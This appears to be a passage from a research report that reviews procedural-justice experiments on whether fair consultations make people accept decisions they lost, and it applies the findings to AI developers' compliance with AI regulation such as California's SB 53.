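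Allan Lind and Tom Tyler explain such behaviour with their group-value model. People depend on groups that could neglect or exploit them, and they see how officials treat them as a sign of their standing in the group. If so, a respectful hearing has value even when it doesn't change the decision, and a contemptuous one does harm. MacCoun mentions a case in which Los Angeles City Council members visibly ignored a strip-club owner's lawyer during a presentation, then ruled against the owner. An appeal court held that citizens had a right to courteous treatment.

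The group-value model also implies that procedure matters less to people who do not feel part of the group. In 1996, Lind, Tyler and two colleagues found that union members were generally more willing to accept their supervisors' decisions if they thought the procedures were fair. The exceptions were the few who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society. So an AI researcher might be hurt if her own professional association dismissed her concerns, while an American company might judge a European consultation mainly by the text it produces.

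Lind later worked with Kees van den Bos on another explanation, fairness heuristic theory. People often have to hand control to an authority whose motives they cannot observe, and they treat a fair procedure as a sign that the authority means well. In their experiments, voice mattered less when people already knew that the authority was trustworthy or untrustworthy, had learned the outcome before the procedure, or knew what others had received. The effect of voice rarely disappeared, and nearly all the direct tests took place in laboratories.

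By this reasoning, a consultation should increase acceptance of rules most when the AI regulator is new and unfamiliar to stakeholders. A developer that has dealt with the same legislators for years and has made up its mind about them will learn little from another hearing.

The three accounts are compatible, and a single developer could have all three motives. But they differ over what a hearing is worth when it cannot change the decision. An instrumentalist would expect it to be worth nothing to anyone who understands the situation. Under the group-value model, it has some worth if the official listens respectfully. According to the fairness heuristic, its worth depends on what else the speaker knows about the official.

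### Having a say after the decision

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tried to separate influence from standing in an experiment published in 1990. They gave 179 undergraduates a work task, and the experimenter decided how much of it each student had to do. Chance determined which of three procedures a student got:

- Some students had no opportunity to comment on the workload.
- Others heard a tentative and demanding work schedule, gave their opinion, and then got a final schedule closer to what they wanted.
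- The rest heard that the schedule was final and would not change, but that the experimenter would welcome their views. He listened, then repeated the original decision in a calm and reassuring tone.

Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest. The experimenter told those who spoke afterwards that nothing they said would matter, but they still rated the procedure significantly fairer than students who had no say did. This is good evidence that voice has some value beyond its influence on the result. The difference between early and late speakers is harder to interpret, because the early speakers also ended up with less work and their ratings may have reflected that.

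The instrumental account is partly right. The late speakers also felt they had more control than the silent students, although they had none. Lind and his colleagues found that this feeling explained some of the effect of voice, but not all of it. They saw the danger that people who mistake a chance to speak for control may think a plainly unfair procedure fair. A decision-maker who hides that he has already decided should be able to fool such people more easily than one who admits it.

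The students who spoke early may have had no more influence than the others. An experimenter has to treat the students in each group alike, so he presumably planned the concession in advance. If so, the students who liked the procedure best were responding to a staged consultation.

### When an empty hearing works, and when it backfires

Ronald Cohen warned in 1985 that employers, whose interests conflict with those of their employees, could offer limited participation to secure loyalty while giving up little. The next year Tyler and Kathleen McGraw argued that people are brought up to look for chances to speak rather than real control over decisions. MacCoun thinks procedural justice researchers, himself included, have often noted this danger but seldom studied it.

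He describes an injury case in which the lawyers had worked out a settlement at a conference with the judge. The plaintiff wanted her day in court, so her lawyer was afraid she would refuse the settlement. The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and let her tell her story, and she then agreed to settle. She may have got what she most wanted, but the terms were the same as before she spoke. A regulator could do much the same by giving a company's chief executive a long private meeting after the text of a rule was final.

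An empty hearing can also leave people angrier than no hearing would. Robert Folger and his colleagues called this the frustration effect. In research on pay they published in 1979, people who had a say normally took a poor share better than people who had none. But when they learned that their peers also thought the division unfair, having had a say made them more resentful. Folger later argued that discontent is greatest when people can easily imagine a better outcome and see little justification for the one they got. Hildreth and colleagues' account may also help explain the effect, because a consultation that leads people to expect what they want makes them more disappointed when they don't get it.

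Letting people speak without giving them influence over the decision is therefore most likely to help when they deal with an authority once, know little about it and hear nothing from others in the same position. It also helps if the official admits that the decision is final, as the experimenter did with the late speakers. People who are falsely promised influence are deceived as well as disappointed, and honesty had the second-largest weight of the items in the Chicago study.

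Large AI developers differ from the students because the same few companies answer one consultation after another and can compare notes through trade associations. Their staff can read every draft, so they know which better outcome they nearly got. A staged consultation seems more likely to frustrate than pacify them, and the weight they give the procedure, V in the earlier arithmetic, could fall below zero. The easiest to pacify are probably academics and small start-ups who comment once, receive a polite acknowledgement and never have time to check the final text.

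### Telling a real consultation from a staged one

MacCoun suggests that researchers compare the signs of fairness an authority gives with how it actually reaches its decisions. A developer can make the same comparison, starting with the agency's reasons for rejecting comments. Those reasons need some content. MacCoun cites research in which disadvantaged people readily accepted "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but explain nothing. An example would be "We considered this proposal but believe the text strikes the right balance." If the agency instead writes "We rejected a 30-day reporting deadline because a stolen model could spread widely within a week," the developer can dispute that reason by showing that stolen models spread more slowly.

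Changes between drafts are better evidence, provided that the drafters did not plan them from the start. An agency can put a harsh clause in its first draft in order to remove it later, much as the experimenter apparently did with the work schedule. Suppose a developer begins by thinking it equally likely that a consultation is real or staged. If 80 per cent of real consultations and 40 per cent of staged ones produce a noticeable change, then seeing one raises the chance that the consultation is real to

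0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67 per cent.

Now suppose the developer sees the agency give way on a point it had publicly defended, and that this happens in 40 per cent of real consultations but only 10 per cent of staged ones. If the developer first thought the two equally likely, the chance that this consultation is real rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why a concession that embarrasses the drafters is stronger evidence than a larger one that doesn't. A change can also be evidence when it goes against the developer's interests. If the agency tightens a rule because a safety group found a loophole, the developer learns that the drafters read comments.

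An unchanged draft is limited evidence that a consultation was a sham, because the comments may have been bad. The dates alone can settle the matter if a minister announces the final threshold while the comment period is still open.

A route of appeal should lead to someone who did not write the rule and who can change the result. The people bound by the rule also have to know that the route exists. In Chicago, only a third of Tyler's respondents knew of any organisation that would hear a complaint about unfair treatment. An AI developer might appeal against an agency's classification of its model, or argue that the rule itself is outside the agency's powers. The developer can also check how earlier appeals were decided. If a review body has rejected fifty in a row, the cases may all have been weak, but a lawyer who reads a dozen of the decisions should be able to tell whether they were.

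## How much a fair procedure moves people who lost

A developer may check an agency's reasons, decide that the consultation was genuine, and still not follow the rule. When people accept a decision that went against them, political scientists call it losers' consent. For a long time, few researchers directly tested whether fair procedures produce it. In 2009, a team of Swedish political scientists reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness and found 52 that reported experiments on the procedure itself. Only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision.

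In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) report 27 of their own experiments and a further check on a national sample. They conclude that democratic governments can do little to make people accept unwelcome policies by changing their decision procedures. Whether people get the result they want affects their acceptance far more.

### Separating the procedure from opinions about it

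Esaiasson and colleagues' model starts with the procedure a government actually uses. This affects how fair people think the decision-making was (path A), and perceived fairness affects how willing they are to accept the decision (path B). Most earlier theory included only these two paths. The model adds outcome favourability, meaning how closely the decision matches what a person wanted beforehand. People who get their way tend to think the procedure was fairer (path C), and they are also more willing to accept the decision for reasons unrelated to fairness (path D).

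A procedure that changes no one's mind can still look effective if people's existing views of a rule affect both how fair they think the procedure was and whether they accept the rule. Suppose a survey finds that the companies that thought California's hearings on SB 53 were fair are also the ones that accept the law. The hearings may have won them over, but companies that already liked the bill would probably have approved of almost any hearings and accepted the law anyway.

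In the first experiment, travellers at Gothenburg's central station read about a proposal to ban religious symbols, such as veils and crucifixes, from local schools, and gave their own view of it. Some then read that residents had decided the matter in a referendum, while others read that expert officials had decided it. The outcome also varied. Finally, the travellers rated how fair the decision-making was and how willing they were to "accept and comply with" the decision.

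With both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, holding a referendum instead of leaving the choice to officials raised perceived fairness by 0.285. Moving from the bottom to the top of the fairness scale went with a rise of 0.378 in acceptance. The effect of the referendum that runs through perceived fairness is therefore

0.285 × 0.378 ≈ 0.108.

A direct effect of −0.011, too small to distinguish from zero, brings the total to 0.097. The same sum for getting one's preferred result is

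0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 ≈ 0.397,

where 0.196 is the effect of the result on perceived fairness and 0.323 its direct effect on acceptance. The travellers answered on seven-point scales, so the referendum moved them a little over half a point and the result moved them about 2.4 points. Someone who lost the referendum was slightly easier to reconcile to the ban than someone overruled by officials, but much harder to reconcile than a winner.

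Path B is the least secure part of the model. The experimenters could randomly assign procedures but not opinions about fairness, and they admit that the influence may run both ways. A traveller who has decided to put up with the ban may conclude that the procedure must have been fair. The total effect of the referendum does not depend on the direction of influence, because chance determined who read about which procedure.

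### Twice as strong, or nine times?

Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as consistently "about twice as strong" as the procedure's, but their own estimates suggest that the gap is larger. Across their 27 main experiments, the median effect was 0.344 for outcome and 0.039 for procedure, a ratio of about nine. The procedure's total effect on acceptance was statistically significant in only seven experiments, and in those the outcome's effect was 1.8 to 5.7 times as large. In eight others, the estimated effect of the supposedly better procedure was slightly negative.

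The table gives five of the experiments, including the check on a national sample.

| Procedures compared | Participants | Effect of procedure on acceptance | Effect of outcome on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum or expert officials (religious symbols) | 312 travellers | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Direct vote or representatives (seizing pupils' phones) | 181 students | 0.082 | 0.466 |
| Neutral vote or interference by the organisers (class money) | 210 students | 0.135 | 0.249 |
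| Experts decide, with or without prior discussion (class money) | 118 students | 0.015, not significant | 0.177 |
| Referendum or local council (ban on begging) | 1,001 adults | 0.024, not significant | 0.416 |

The two experiments on class money involved a real decision. Researchers gave each school class about $290, which it would either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The version in which experts decided is the closest of all 27 experiments to a consultation on an AI rule. Letting the students discuss the choice first raised their rating of the procedure's fairness by 0.166 but barely changed their willingness to accept the decision. The sample was small, so the true effect on acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.10, which is modest even at the top of the range.

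Interference had a larger effect. In some classes, the organisers sided with the losing option and made the students vote again, and the procedure then mattered more than half as much as the outcome. Most of the other experiments compared two procedures that Swedes might reasonably find acceptable, such as a referendum and a council vote, whereas this one compared a fair vote with a plainly unfair one. It is only one experiment, but it suggests that governments have more to lose from blatant unfairness than to gain from improving a decent procedure. By that reasoning, a legislature would gain little acceptance from a fourth hearing on an AI bill and could lose a good deal by rerunning a committee vote until its preferred side won.

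Asking people to imagine a decision may also exaggerate how much they mind losing. In two of the experiments, students only imagined the choice between charity and a party, and the outcome had effects of 0.51 and 0.53. When classes decided what to do with real money, the effects ranged from 0.11 to 0.36. The comparison is rough because the two imaginary versions had only about 60 students each. The gap may exist because the real classes had debated the choice for about twenty minutes and would still share a classroom afterwards.

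### Losers compared with winners, or with other losers

Werner and Marien (2022) argue in *Process vs. Outcome?* that people who lose under a participatory procedure should be compared with people who lose when elected representatives decide as usual. They object to the usual comparison with winners, because a referendum will nearly always fail if losers must end up as content as winners. In twelve experiments with 5,352 participants in the Netherlands and Sweden, people thought the participatory procedure fairer every time, even when they disliked the result.

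Nine of the twelve experiments reuse Esaiasson's data, so the two teams largely agree about the facts. The three new experiments used short animated films about a Dutch town that either left a decision to its council or convened a forum of 40 residents chosen by lot. When the decision was whether to open a reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees, the forum raised perceived fairness by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and getting the preferred result raised it by 0.13. But when the town had money for either more police officers or more social workers, the forum raised perceived fairness by 0.24, and getting the preferred result raised it by only 0.04. The result may have mattered so little there because the losers still got something useful for their town.

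Werner and Marien's best evidence about losers comes from the Swedish study of a begging ban. Participation raised perceived fairness by 0.20 among people who disliked the decision, but only by about 0.06 among those who liked it, so an average over both groups understates the effect on the people a fair procedure is supposed to win over. The gain in acceptance would still be small. If perceived fairness raised acceptance among losers at the rate Esaiasson and colleagues found for their whole sample, 0.467, the gain would be about 0.09, and the direct effect of −0.034 would reduce it to about 0.06.

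For AI rules, Werner and Marien make the better comparison, because how content the winners are has no bearing on whether a fair procedure wins over a dissenter. But their reply to Esaiasson and colleagues is limited because they measured only perceived fairness. Esaiasson and colleagues had argued that a fair procedure does little for acceptance, even if it affects perceived fairness.

Path C also raises the worry that people who know the result may hardly judge the procedure at all. *The Resilient Effect of Process on Perceived Fairness and Legitimacy* (Hankinson, 2025) tested this in two survey experiments on permits for wind turbines. Before judging the process, some respondents learned whether the turbines had been approved, and others did not. Respondents thought the process was less fair and less legitimate when the state controlled it and the public had little input, and knowing the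 result made no difference to this. So people who lose still take account of how a decision was made. But the process affected legitimacy only about half as much as getting the preferred result did.

Hankinson concludes that when people are asked about a process after the decision, their answers may largely reflect how they feel about the result. The same may be true of what AI companies say about a consultation once the rules are final, so it would be more informative to ask them before the vote.

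### Losers doubt that anyone listened

Politicians can also try to show that they have paid attention. In Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016), *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, 975 Swedish adults read about politicians deciding whether to let more immigrants stay permanently. In one version, the politicians decided without much public debate. In another, they said they had closely followed a wide public debate, and in a third, they had also explained their own views. The researchers deliberately made these signals obvious to give responsiveness the best chance of having an effect.

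On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated complying as 1.2 points more important when they read that politicians had listened. Listening and explaining together raised the rating by 1.0 points, so the explanation seems to have added nothing. Getting the decision they preferred raised it by 3.1 points. The 1.2-point figure probably overstates the effect of listening, because the "listening" version also included a public debate and the version it was compared with did not.

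Satisfaction with the decision, by contrast, rose 5.2 points when people got the result they preferred and only 0.6 when they were listened to. Being listened to therefore did more for people's willingness to comply than for their opinion of the policy, as one would expect if accepting a decision is different from agreeing with it.

Whether politicians had followed majority opinion made no difference to compliance once the researchers accounted for whether people had got what they wanted. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to pacify losers with Waldron's answer that most people were on the other side. His argument is about what losers ought to do, so the result does not refute it, but these losers did not seem to find that answer persuasive. They might have felt differently if they had lost an actual vote, rather than seen politicians follow public opinion.

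Even with such obvious signals, people who disliked the decision rated the politicians 1.2 points less responsive than people who liked it. The signals are weaker outside an experiment. Esaiasson and colleagues also followed a dispute in a wealthy Swedish suburb, where the council proposed reorganising schools, affecting nearly 700 children. Parents protested for months, and the council then spared some of the schools. The researchers surveyed 214 protesters before and after the compromise.

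Before the decision, 95 per cent of the parents opposed the plan. Afterwards, 47 per cent were satisfied and 53 per cent were not, although all had seen the same council follow the same process. The satisfied parents rated the councillors as more responsive and became happier with local democracy, while the dissatisfied parents' view of local democracy hardly changed. To protect the parents' privacy, the researchers did not record whose school had survived, so they could not confirm that the satisfied parents were the ones who had benefited. However, about half of the parents had benefited, which is consistent with that explanation.

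Concessions on an AI bill could split its opponents in the same way. Suppose legislators respond to complaints by exempting companies below a certain revenue. The exempted start-ups would probably say the legislature had listened, and the large developers would probably say it hadn't, but we would learn little about the hearings from either claim. The concession would still be politically useful because it reduces opposition, but it does so by giving some opponents what they want.

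### Consulting after the decision

Governments usually put their effort into the period before a decision. *Det är inte över förrän det är över* ("It's not over until it's over"; de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) summarises two experiments on what officials do afterwards. In the first, 2,911 people read that their own municipality was closing a school, and half were told that a friend had a child there. In the second, 3,704 people read about a school closure and imagined that the school was their own child's.

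People in the parents' position accepted the closure less readily, but they were more accepting when the municipality told parents about it directly, explained what it would achieve, such as better teaching, and let them influence how it was carried out. These steps helped whether or not the municipality had consulted parents beforehand. De Fine Licht and colleagues observe that real municipalities often refer angry parents to earlier reports or declare the process over instead.

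Students in the 1990 workload experiment could speak after the decision but change nothing. Parents who help arrange the school buses do have some influence, though not over the closure. A regulator could offer similar influence once an AI law has passed. For example, California could let developers help design the form for reporting safety incidents while keeping the 15-day deadline. A company that thinks the duty to report is pointless may still care a lot whether the form takes an hour or a week to fill in. Some of its gratitude would be for the easier form, though, not for the fairness of the procedure.

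### An experiment in which everyone lost

Most of these studies mix winners and losers. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) arranged for all 181 of their American participants to lose. The participants voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then learned that the decision had gone against them, whatever position they had taken.

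About half of the participants had earlier spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half saw a map that arranged other participants by an AI model's prediction of how much they would support the proposal. These viewers could open a person's profile, read about that person's experience and hear it in the person's own voice. The study randomly assigned people to get the interview, the map, both or neither.

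The map raised losers' trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and their understanding of how it was made by 0.77. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose by only 0.34 (90 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), and their support for the policies themselves did not measurably change. They may therefore have become more willing to go along with the decision without coming to agree with it.

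Voice had less effect on its own: the interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly affect their trust or their willingness to abide by the decision. It also weakened the map's effect on trust, from 0.71 among people who had not been interviewed to about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants felt more invested and took losing harder, which is consistent with Folger's frustration effect. The companies and safety groups that work hardest on a consultation may likewise have the most reason to resent its result.

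In follow-up interviews, several participants wanted to know why a proposal had failed, and one complained that majority support was not a reason. Another came close to describing the kind of acceptance this report is about. She said she had to honour the decision, then added, "Can I protest it? Can I write letters? Yes."

The researchers chose which profiles each person in the experiment saw so that the map would fit the result. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw mostly opponents, and opponents saw mostly supporters. This was a sensible way to keep the conditions comparable, but it means that selected testimonies, though sincere, increased people's trust in a decision fixed in advance. That is troubling because an agency could do the same with the comments it chooses to publish, and the public might never find out.

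### From stated acceptance to conduct

Almost all the evidence so far rests on what people say they would do. Someone can tell a researcher that they would accept a ban on begging without having to act on it. The Swedish field experiments came closest to measuring behavior when they asked students whether they would comply with the decision about the class money or work against it, but those answers were also only statements of intent.

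*How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-makers* (Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, 2017) found in an economic experiment that participants who could state their opinion before an authority decided treated it more kindly afterwards, whatever it had decided. This is evidence that voice can change what people do as well as what they report. However, people can treat a decision-maker kindly without obeying its rules. For example, a company might be courteous to a regulator and still write a safety framework with no substance.

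Research on policing has looked at compliance itself, but mostly through surveys. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed this research in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) and found that people who think the police treat them fairly usually also see the police as legitimate and report obeying the law more. They did not think anyone had shown that fair treatment causes the obedience. People who already respect rules may get on better with the police and break fewer laws, and people who break laws may have worse encounters with officers as a result. Tyler replied the same year, in *Procedural Justice and Policing: A Rush to Judgment?*, that the wider literature, including research on workplaces, supports a causal link better than Nagin and Telep allowed.

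In Tyler's Chicago survey, people's earlier opinions predicted their later compliance, but a settled respect for rules would produce the same pattern. The case that fair procedures cause the change is more convincing for attitudes, which have been tested in experiments, than for lawbreaking, which would require an experimenter to change how officials behave and then track offences. Nagin and Telep's objection that causation hasn't been shown seems right for AI rules, where nobody has run even the surveys.

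A small shift in average attitudes on a seven-point scale doesn't show how many people would change their conduct, because that depends on how close they already were to complying, which the scale doesn't measure. Suppose that for 100 companies, the cost of complying minus the expected loss from refusing is spread evenly between −10 and 10. Half of them comply out of self-interest. A fair procedure worth 1 to each company would lead five more to comply, and one worth 4 would lead twenty more to comply. If most companies were instead just above zero, a procedure worth only 1 could persuade nearly all the holdouts.

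### From citizens to experts and companies

Most people in these studies were Swedish students or members of the public, but a few were closer to being experts on the rule in question. Two of the experiments in Esaiasson and colleagues asked teachers and other school staff about the ban on religious symbols, which they would have had to live with at work. A referendum did not significantly raise their opinion of the procedure or their acceptance of the decision in either experiment. Perhaps teachers, like AI engineers, think outsiders should not settle such matters by vote. But the samples were small, with 142 and 131 people, and the estimates for teachers were positive. The largest effect of procedure in any of the 27 experiments was 0.175, among political science students comparing a referendum with a decision by expert officials. These students presumably know more than most people about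 how governments decide, so people with expertise in procedures may respond differently from people with expertise in the subject of the rule.

None of the experiments gave participants reason to think the decision would cause a disaster. A safety researcher who thinks a rule will get people killed has more at stake than a student who wanted a party, and a fair procedure may matter less to people who see an issue as a moral one.

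The finding most likely to carry over to AI rules is that people judge a procedure to be fairer when they win than when they lose. This appeared in 25 of the 27 Swedish experiments, and a company's public affairs staff also have professional reasons to call a consultation unfair when they lose. Complaints from losing companies and praise from winning ones are therefore both weak evidence of how good a process was.

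The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. A participant reads one vignette about an authority she will never deal with, while a frontier developer deals with the same regulators for years. Esaiasson and colleagues limit their claim to the acceptance of particular decisions and acknowledge that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over time. If so, a decade of fair hearings might improve compliance with SB 53 a good deal even if a single hearing did almost nothing, and a half-hour experiment would not detect that cumulative effect.

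A developer's attitude to SB 53 also matters more than a Swede's attitude to a ban on begging, because the developer has far more scope to evade the law. The Swede can do little to obstruct the ban, so her acceptance may not matter much to the council. A developer also rarely wins or loses outright, since it may get the reporting deadline it asked for but lose on the penalties. Its lawyers may have attended the hearings and thought them fair, while the executives who set the compliance budget have never heard of the hearings.

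## Moral conviction, and researchers asked to hold back their own work

Some dissenters oppose an AI rule because it costs too much or won't work. Others think it is wrong in the way lying or theft is wrong. Psychologists call such a view a moral conviction. The social psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues have long argued that people who hold one care much less about how a decision was made. The Swedish experiments found only small gains from fair procedure, mostly on relatively ordinary questions. If Skitka is right, fair procedure may do almost nothing to make a rule acceptable to the dissenters who care most.

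### Measuring a moral conviction

In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) measure moral conviction by asking people, for example, how much their feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", with five answers from "not at all" to "very much". The researchers don't decide in advance which issues are moral, because people differ. Some hold their view of abortion as a matter of principle, while others simply want protection against an unwanted pregnancy.

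Moral conviction also differs from strength of feeling. A developer's lawyer may be certain that a 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is too short, and care a great deal about it, without thinking the deadline immoral.

Skitka and colleagues contrast moral convictions with preferences and conventions. A convention such as driving on the right applies because a group or authority has adopted it, and Americans willingly switch sides when they visit Britain. Moral convictions don't depend on a group or authority. Across 21 issues, people with stronger convictions were more inclined to see their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid everywhere (0.44).

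This explains why such people still disagree after a vote, but they could accept the decision without agreeing with it. Skitka's more important claim is that they often refuse to treat the decision as binding.

### A ruling on assisted suicide

Oregon's voters twice approved a law that lets doctors help terminally ill patients end their lives. In *Gonzales v. Oregon*, the US Supreme Court considered whether the federal attorney general could block the practice by controlling the drugs involved, or whether each state could decide for itself. The Court ruled for Oregon in January 2006.

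Skitka's team used the case as a natural experiment. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the team planned to question a nationally representative panel, with extra respondents from Oregon, over the course of the case. The team recorded people's views of the Court before anyone knew the result, so disappointment with the ruling could not have affected those views.

In *Gut Reactions*, Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka (2009) surveyed 727 Americans and found that people with stronger moral convictions about assisted suicide had less trust in the US Supreme Court to decide the issue, while more religious people had more trust in it.

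After the Court ruled on assisted suicide, the strength of people's moral convictions was a better predictor than their earlier opinion of the Court of whether they thought the decision fair and accepted it. Moral opponents of assisted suicide thought the ruling unfair and not binding, even if they had previously considered the Court legitimate, and moral supporters thought the opposite. *Moral and religious convictions* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the ruling also led moral supporters to see the Court as more legitimate and moral opponents to see it as less so. The team later found the same pattern after the Court struck down bans on same-sex marriage.

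Religious conviction worked differently from moral conviction, and the two overlapped only slightly (a correlation of 0.32). People with strong religious convictions about assisted suicide uniformly opposed the decision, but their view of the Court's legitimacy did not change. Strong opposition to a ruling therefore isn't enough to turn people against the institution that made it. Skitka and colleagues think the difference arises because religious beliefs, unlike moral ones, depend on an authority.

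The study has two weaknesses as evidence about compliance. Moral conviction was not randomly assigned, so people who held one may have differed from the rest in other ways. The ruling also required nothing of most respondents, so they had no way to disobey it, even if they told a researcher it wasn't binding.

### Does conviction really override procedure?

*Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?* (Napier and Tyler, 2008) re-examined the case for Skitka's theory and questioned whether moral conviction cancels the influence of fair procedure. Skitka and Mullen replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008) that it does. When people had strong convictions, what they thought of the procedure beforehand had "surprisingly little or no effect" on whether they accepted the decision. Skitka and Mullen conceded that people's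 earlier opinion of the procedure sometimes predicted their later opinion of it, even when those people had a moral stake in the result.

Skitka and Mullen are right to prefer answers given before the decision, because losers tend to rate a procedure as less fair afterwards. But an earlier opinion of the Supreme Court is a crude measure of how fairly people think it handled a particular case. A person can respect the Court in general and still think that it refused to listen this time, so the effect may be weak partly because perceived fairness was poorly measured.

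Experiments that assign the procedure at random avoid this problem, and they mostly support Skitka. In one that Skitka and colleagues describe, some participants had a say in how a group divided a donation to a charity, and others did not. The charity's aims either agreed or clashed with their views on abortion. Having a say made the procedure seem fairer, but among people with strong convictions, only the charity's aims affected how fair they thought the decision was. In another experiment, a criminal defendant was either executed after a fair trial or killed by a vigilante. Participants who were sure that he was guilty thought his death equally fair either way, and the trial made a difference only when his guilt was unclear.

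In a behavioural study by Mullen and Nadler (2008), participants read about a legal decision that supported, opposed or was unrelated to their moral convictions, then filled in a questionnaire with a pen they were supposed to return. More of them stole the pen after reading about a decision that opposed their convictions than after one that supported them. Stealing a pen is a very small offence, but the pen had nothing to do with the court, so a developer outraged by one AI rule might also become careless about other rules.

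*Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports five experiments on this kind of spillover. In the third, 608 Americans read about John, whom the police fined $1,000 and sentenced to 100 hours of community service for a noisy protest in a park. Some read that he was protesting against government corruption, others that he was protesting against animal cruelty laws. The police had a reputation either for fairness and transparency or for corruption and bias. A good reputation raised their perceived legitimacy from 3.48 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale, but it had no effect on how willing participants said they would be to comply with the police. John's cause did affect willingness, which averaged 5.34 when participants disagreed with his protest and 4.80 when they agreed with it.

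A heavy fine for protesting against corruption might look like proof of corruption, so Alam and Rai repeated the experiment with fliers for and against littering and reported the same pattern. They still tested only a reputation, which is weaker than a hearing. The effects on compliance were also modest. In the second experiment, the police announced that they would start closing the park at night. Willingness to obey fell from 5.93 to 5.48 among people who sympathised with John, so most of them still expected to stay out of the park.

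In terms of the earlier arithmetic, these findings suggest that moral conviction pushes V, the weight a dissenter gives to a fair process, towards zero. It may also raise C, the burden of complying, by adding the strain of acting against one's conscience, which isn't counted in any compliance budget. A regulator would then have to rely on S, the consequences of refusing, or change the rule.

### Euthanasia in Finland

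*A matter of life or death* (Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä, 2019) reports a further test on euthanasia, which many people see as a moral issue. In December 2017, Finland's parliament was considering a citizens' initiative to legalise it, which had more than 63,000 signatures. The researchers asked 1,243 Finns for their own view, then had them read about a group that had discussed the question and made a recommendation. They randomly varied whether the group consisted of experts, ordinary citizens or members of parliament, whether it recommended legalisation, and whether it gave a reason. The reason given was either the free will of patients in intolerable pain, in favour of legalisation, or that euthanasia is a slippery slope, against it.

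Whether people got the recommendation they preferred mattered most. It accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation on an index of perceived legitimacy, while the kind of group that made the recommendation accounted for about 1 per cent. People rated the process as most legitimate when experts had made the recommendation and least legitimate when politicians had.

Giving a reason did not help on average, and it divided people further. The table shows how acceptable they found the process on a scale from 0 to 1, as a simple average over the three kinds of group.

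| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked the recommendation | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Liked the recommendation | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Gap | 0.11 | 0.19 |

Most of the wider gap comes from people who got their way and liked the process even more after reading an argument they agreed with. The others hardly changed their view of the process, though Christensen and colleagues describe the wider gap as a possible backfire effect. The reasons were also stock arguments that any Finn who followed the debate had already heard. Christensen and colleagues suggest that officials should answer people's specific concerns instead.

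The experiment fits Skitka's theory but doesn't test it directly, because the researchers didn't ask how far respondents saw euthanasia as a moral question. About 71 per cent of respondents favoured legalisation, so most of those who disagreed with the outcome were people who wanted legalisation and read that the group had advised against it. Even they rated the process above the middle of the scale. The outcome also affected judgements of the process no more than it had among the Gothenburg travellers who read about religious symbols. Either many Finns did not hold their view as a moral conviction, or moral conviction affects whether people accept a decision more than it affects what they think of the procedure.

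### The pause on recombinant DNA

None of these participants had to give up their own work, but biologists have done so at the request of other biologists. The first case involved recombinant DNA, a technique developed in the early 1970s for joining DNA from different species and copying it in bacteria.

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The group had no power to enforce the pause, but Berg later recalled that all scientists observed it, though some resented it.

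Peer pressure was probably the main reason researchers observed the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and they depended on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen's Stanford laboratory supplied a widely used plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) on condition that recipients did not use it for the most worrying experiments. Researchers also gave up little, since the pause was to last only until an international meeting could discuss the risks.

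About 150 people, most of them scientists, attended that meeting at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions, so that riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed restrictions, and Joshua Lederberg feared that recommendations would become law. Both were heavily outvoted. The night before the final session, lawyers had warned the scientists that they could be liable for injuries and that outsiders might regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. It is hard to say how many people voted for the precautions because of the quality of the discussion and how many because of that warning.

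The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, which confined the argument to containment. In Skitka's terms, containment is closer to a convention than a moral question, and people are more willing to leave conventions to an authority. The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, but it also left anyone who thought it wrong to mix the genes of different species with no opportunity to argue the point.

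In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. The guidelines did not cover private companies, though many said they would follow them. Watson kept attacking the rules in public, but the leading objectors appear to have complied. By then they had a strong financial reason to comply, whereas researchers had observed the 1974 pause without payment or enforcement. The objectors' compliance is therefore weaker evidence about the fairness of Asilomar than the pause is about the influence of peers.

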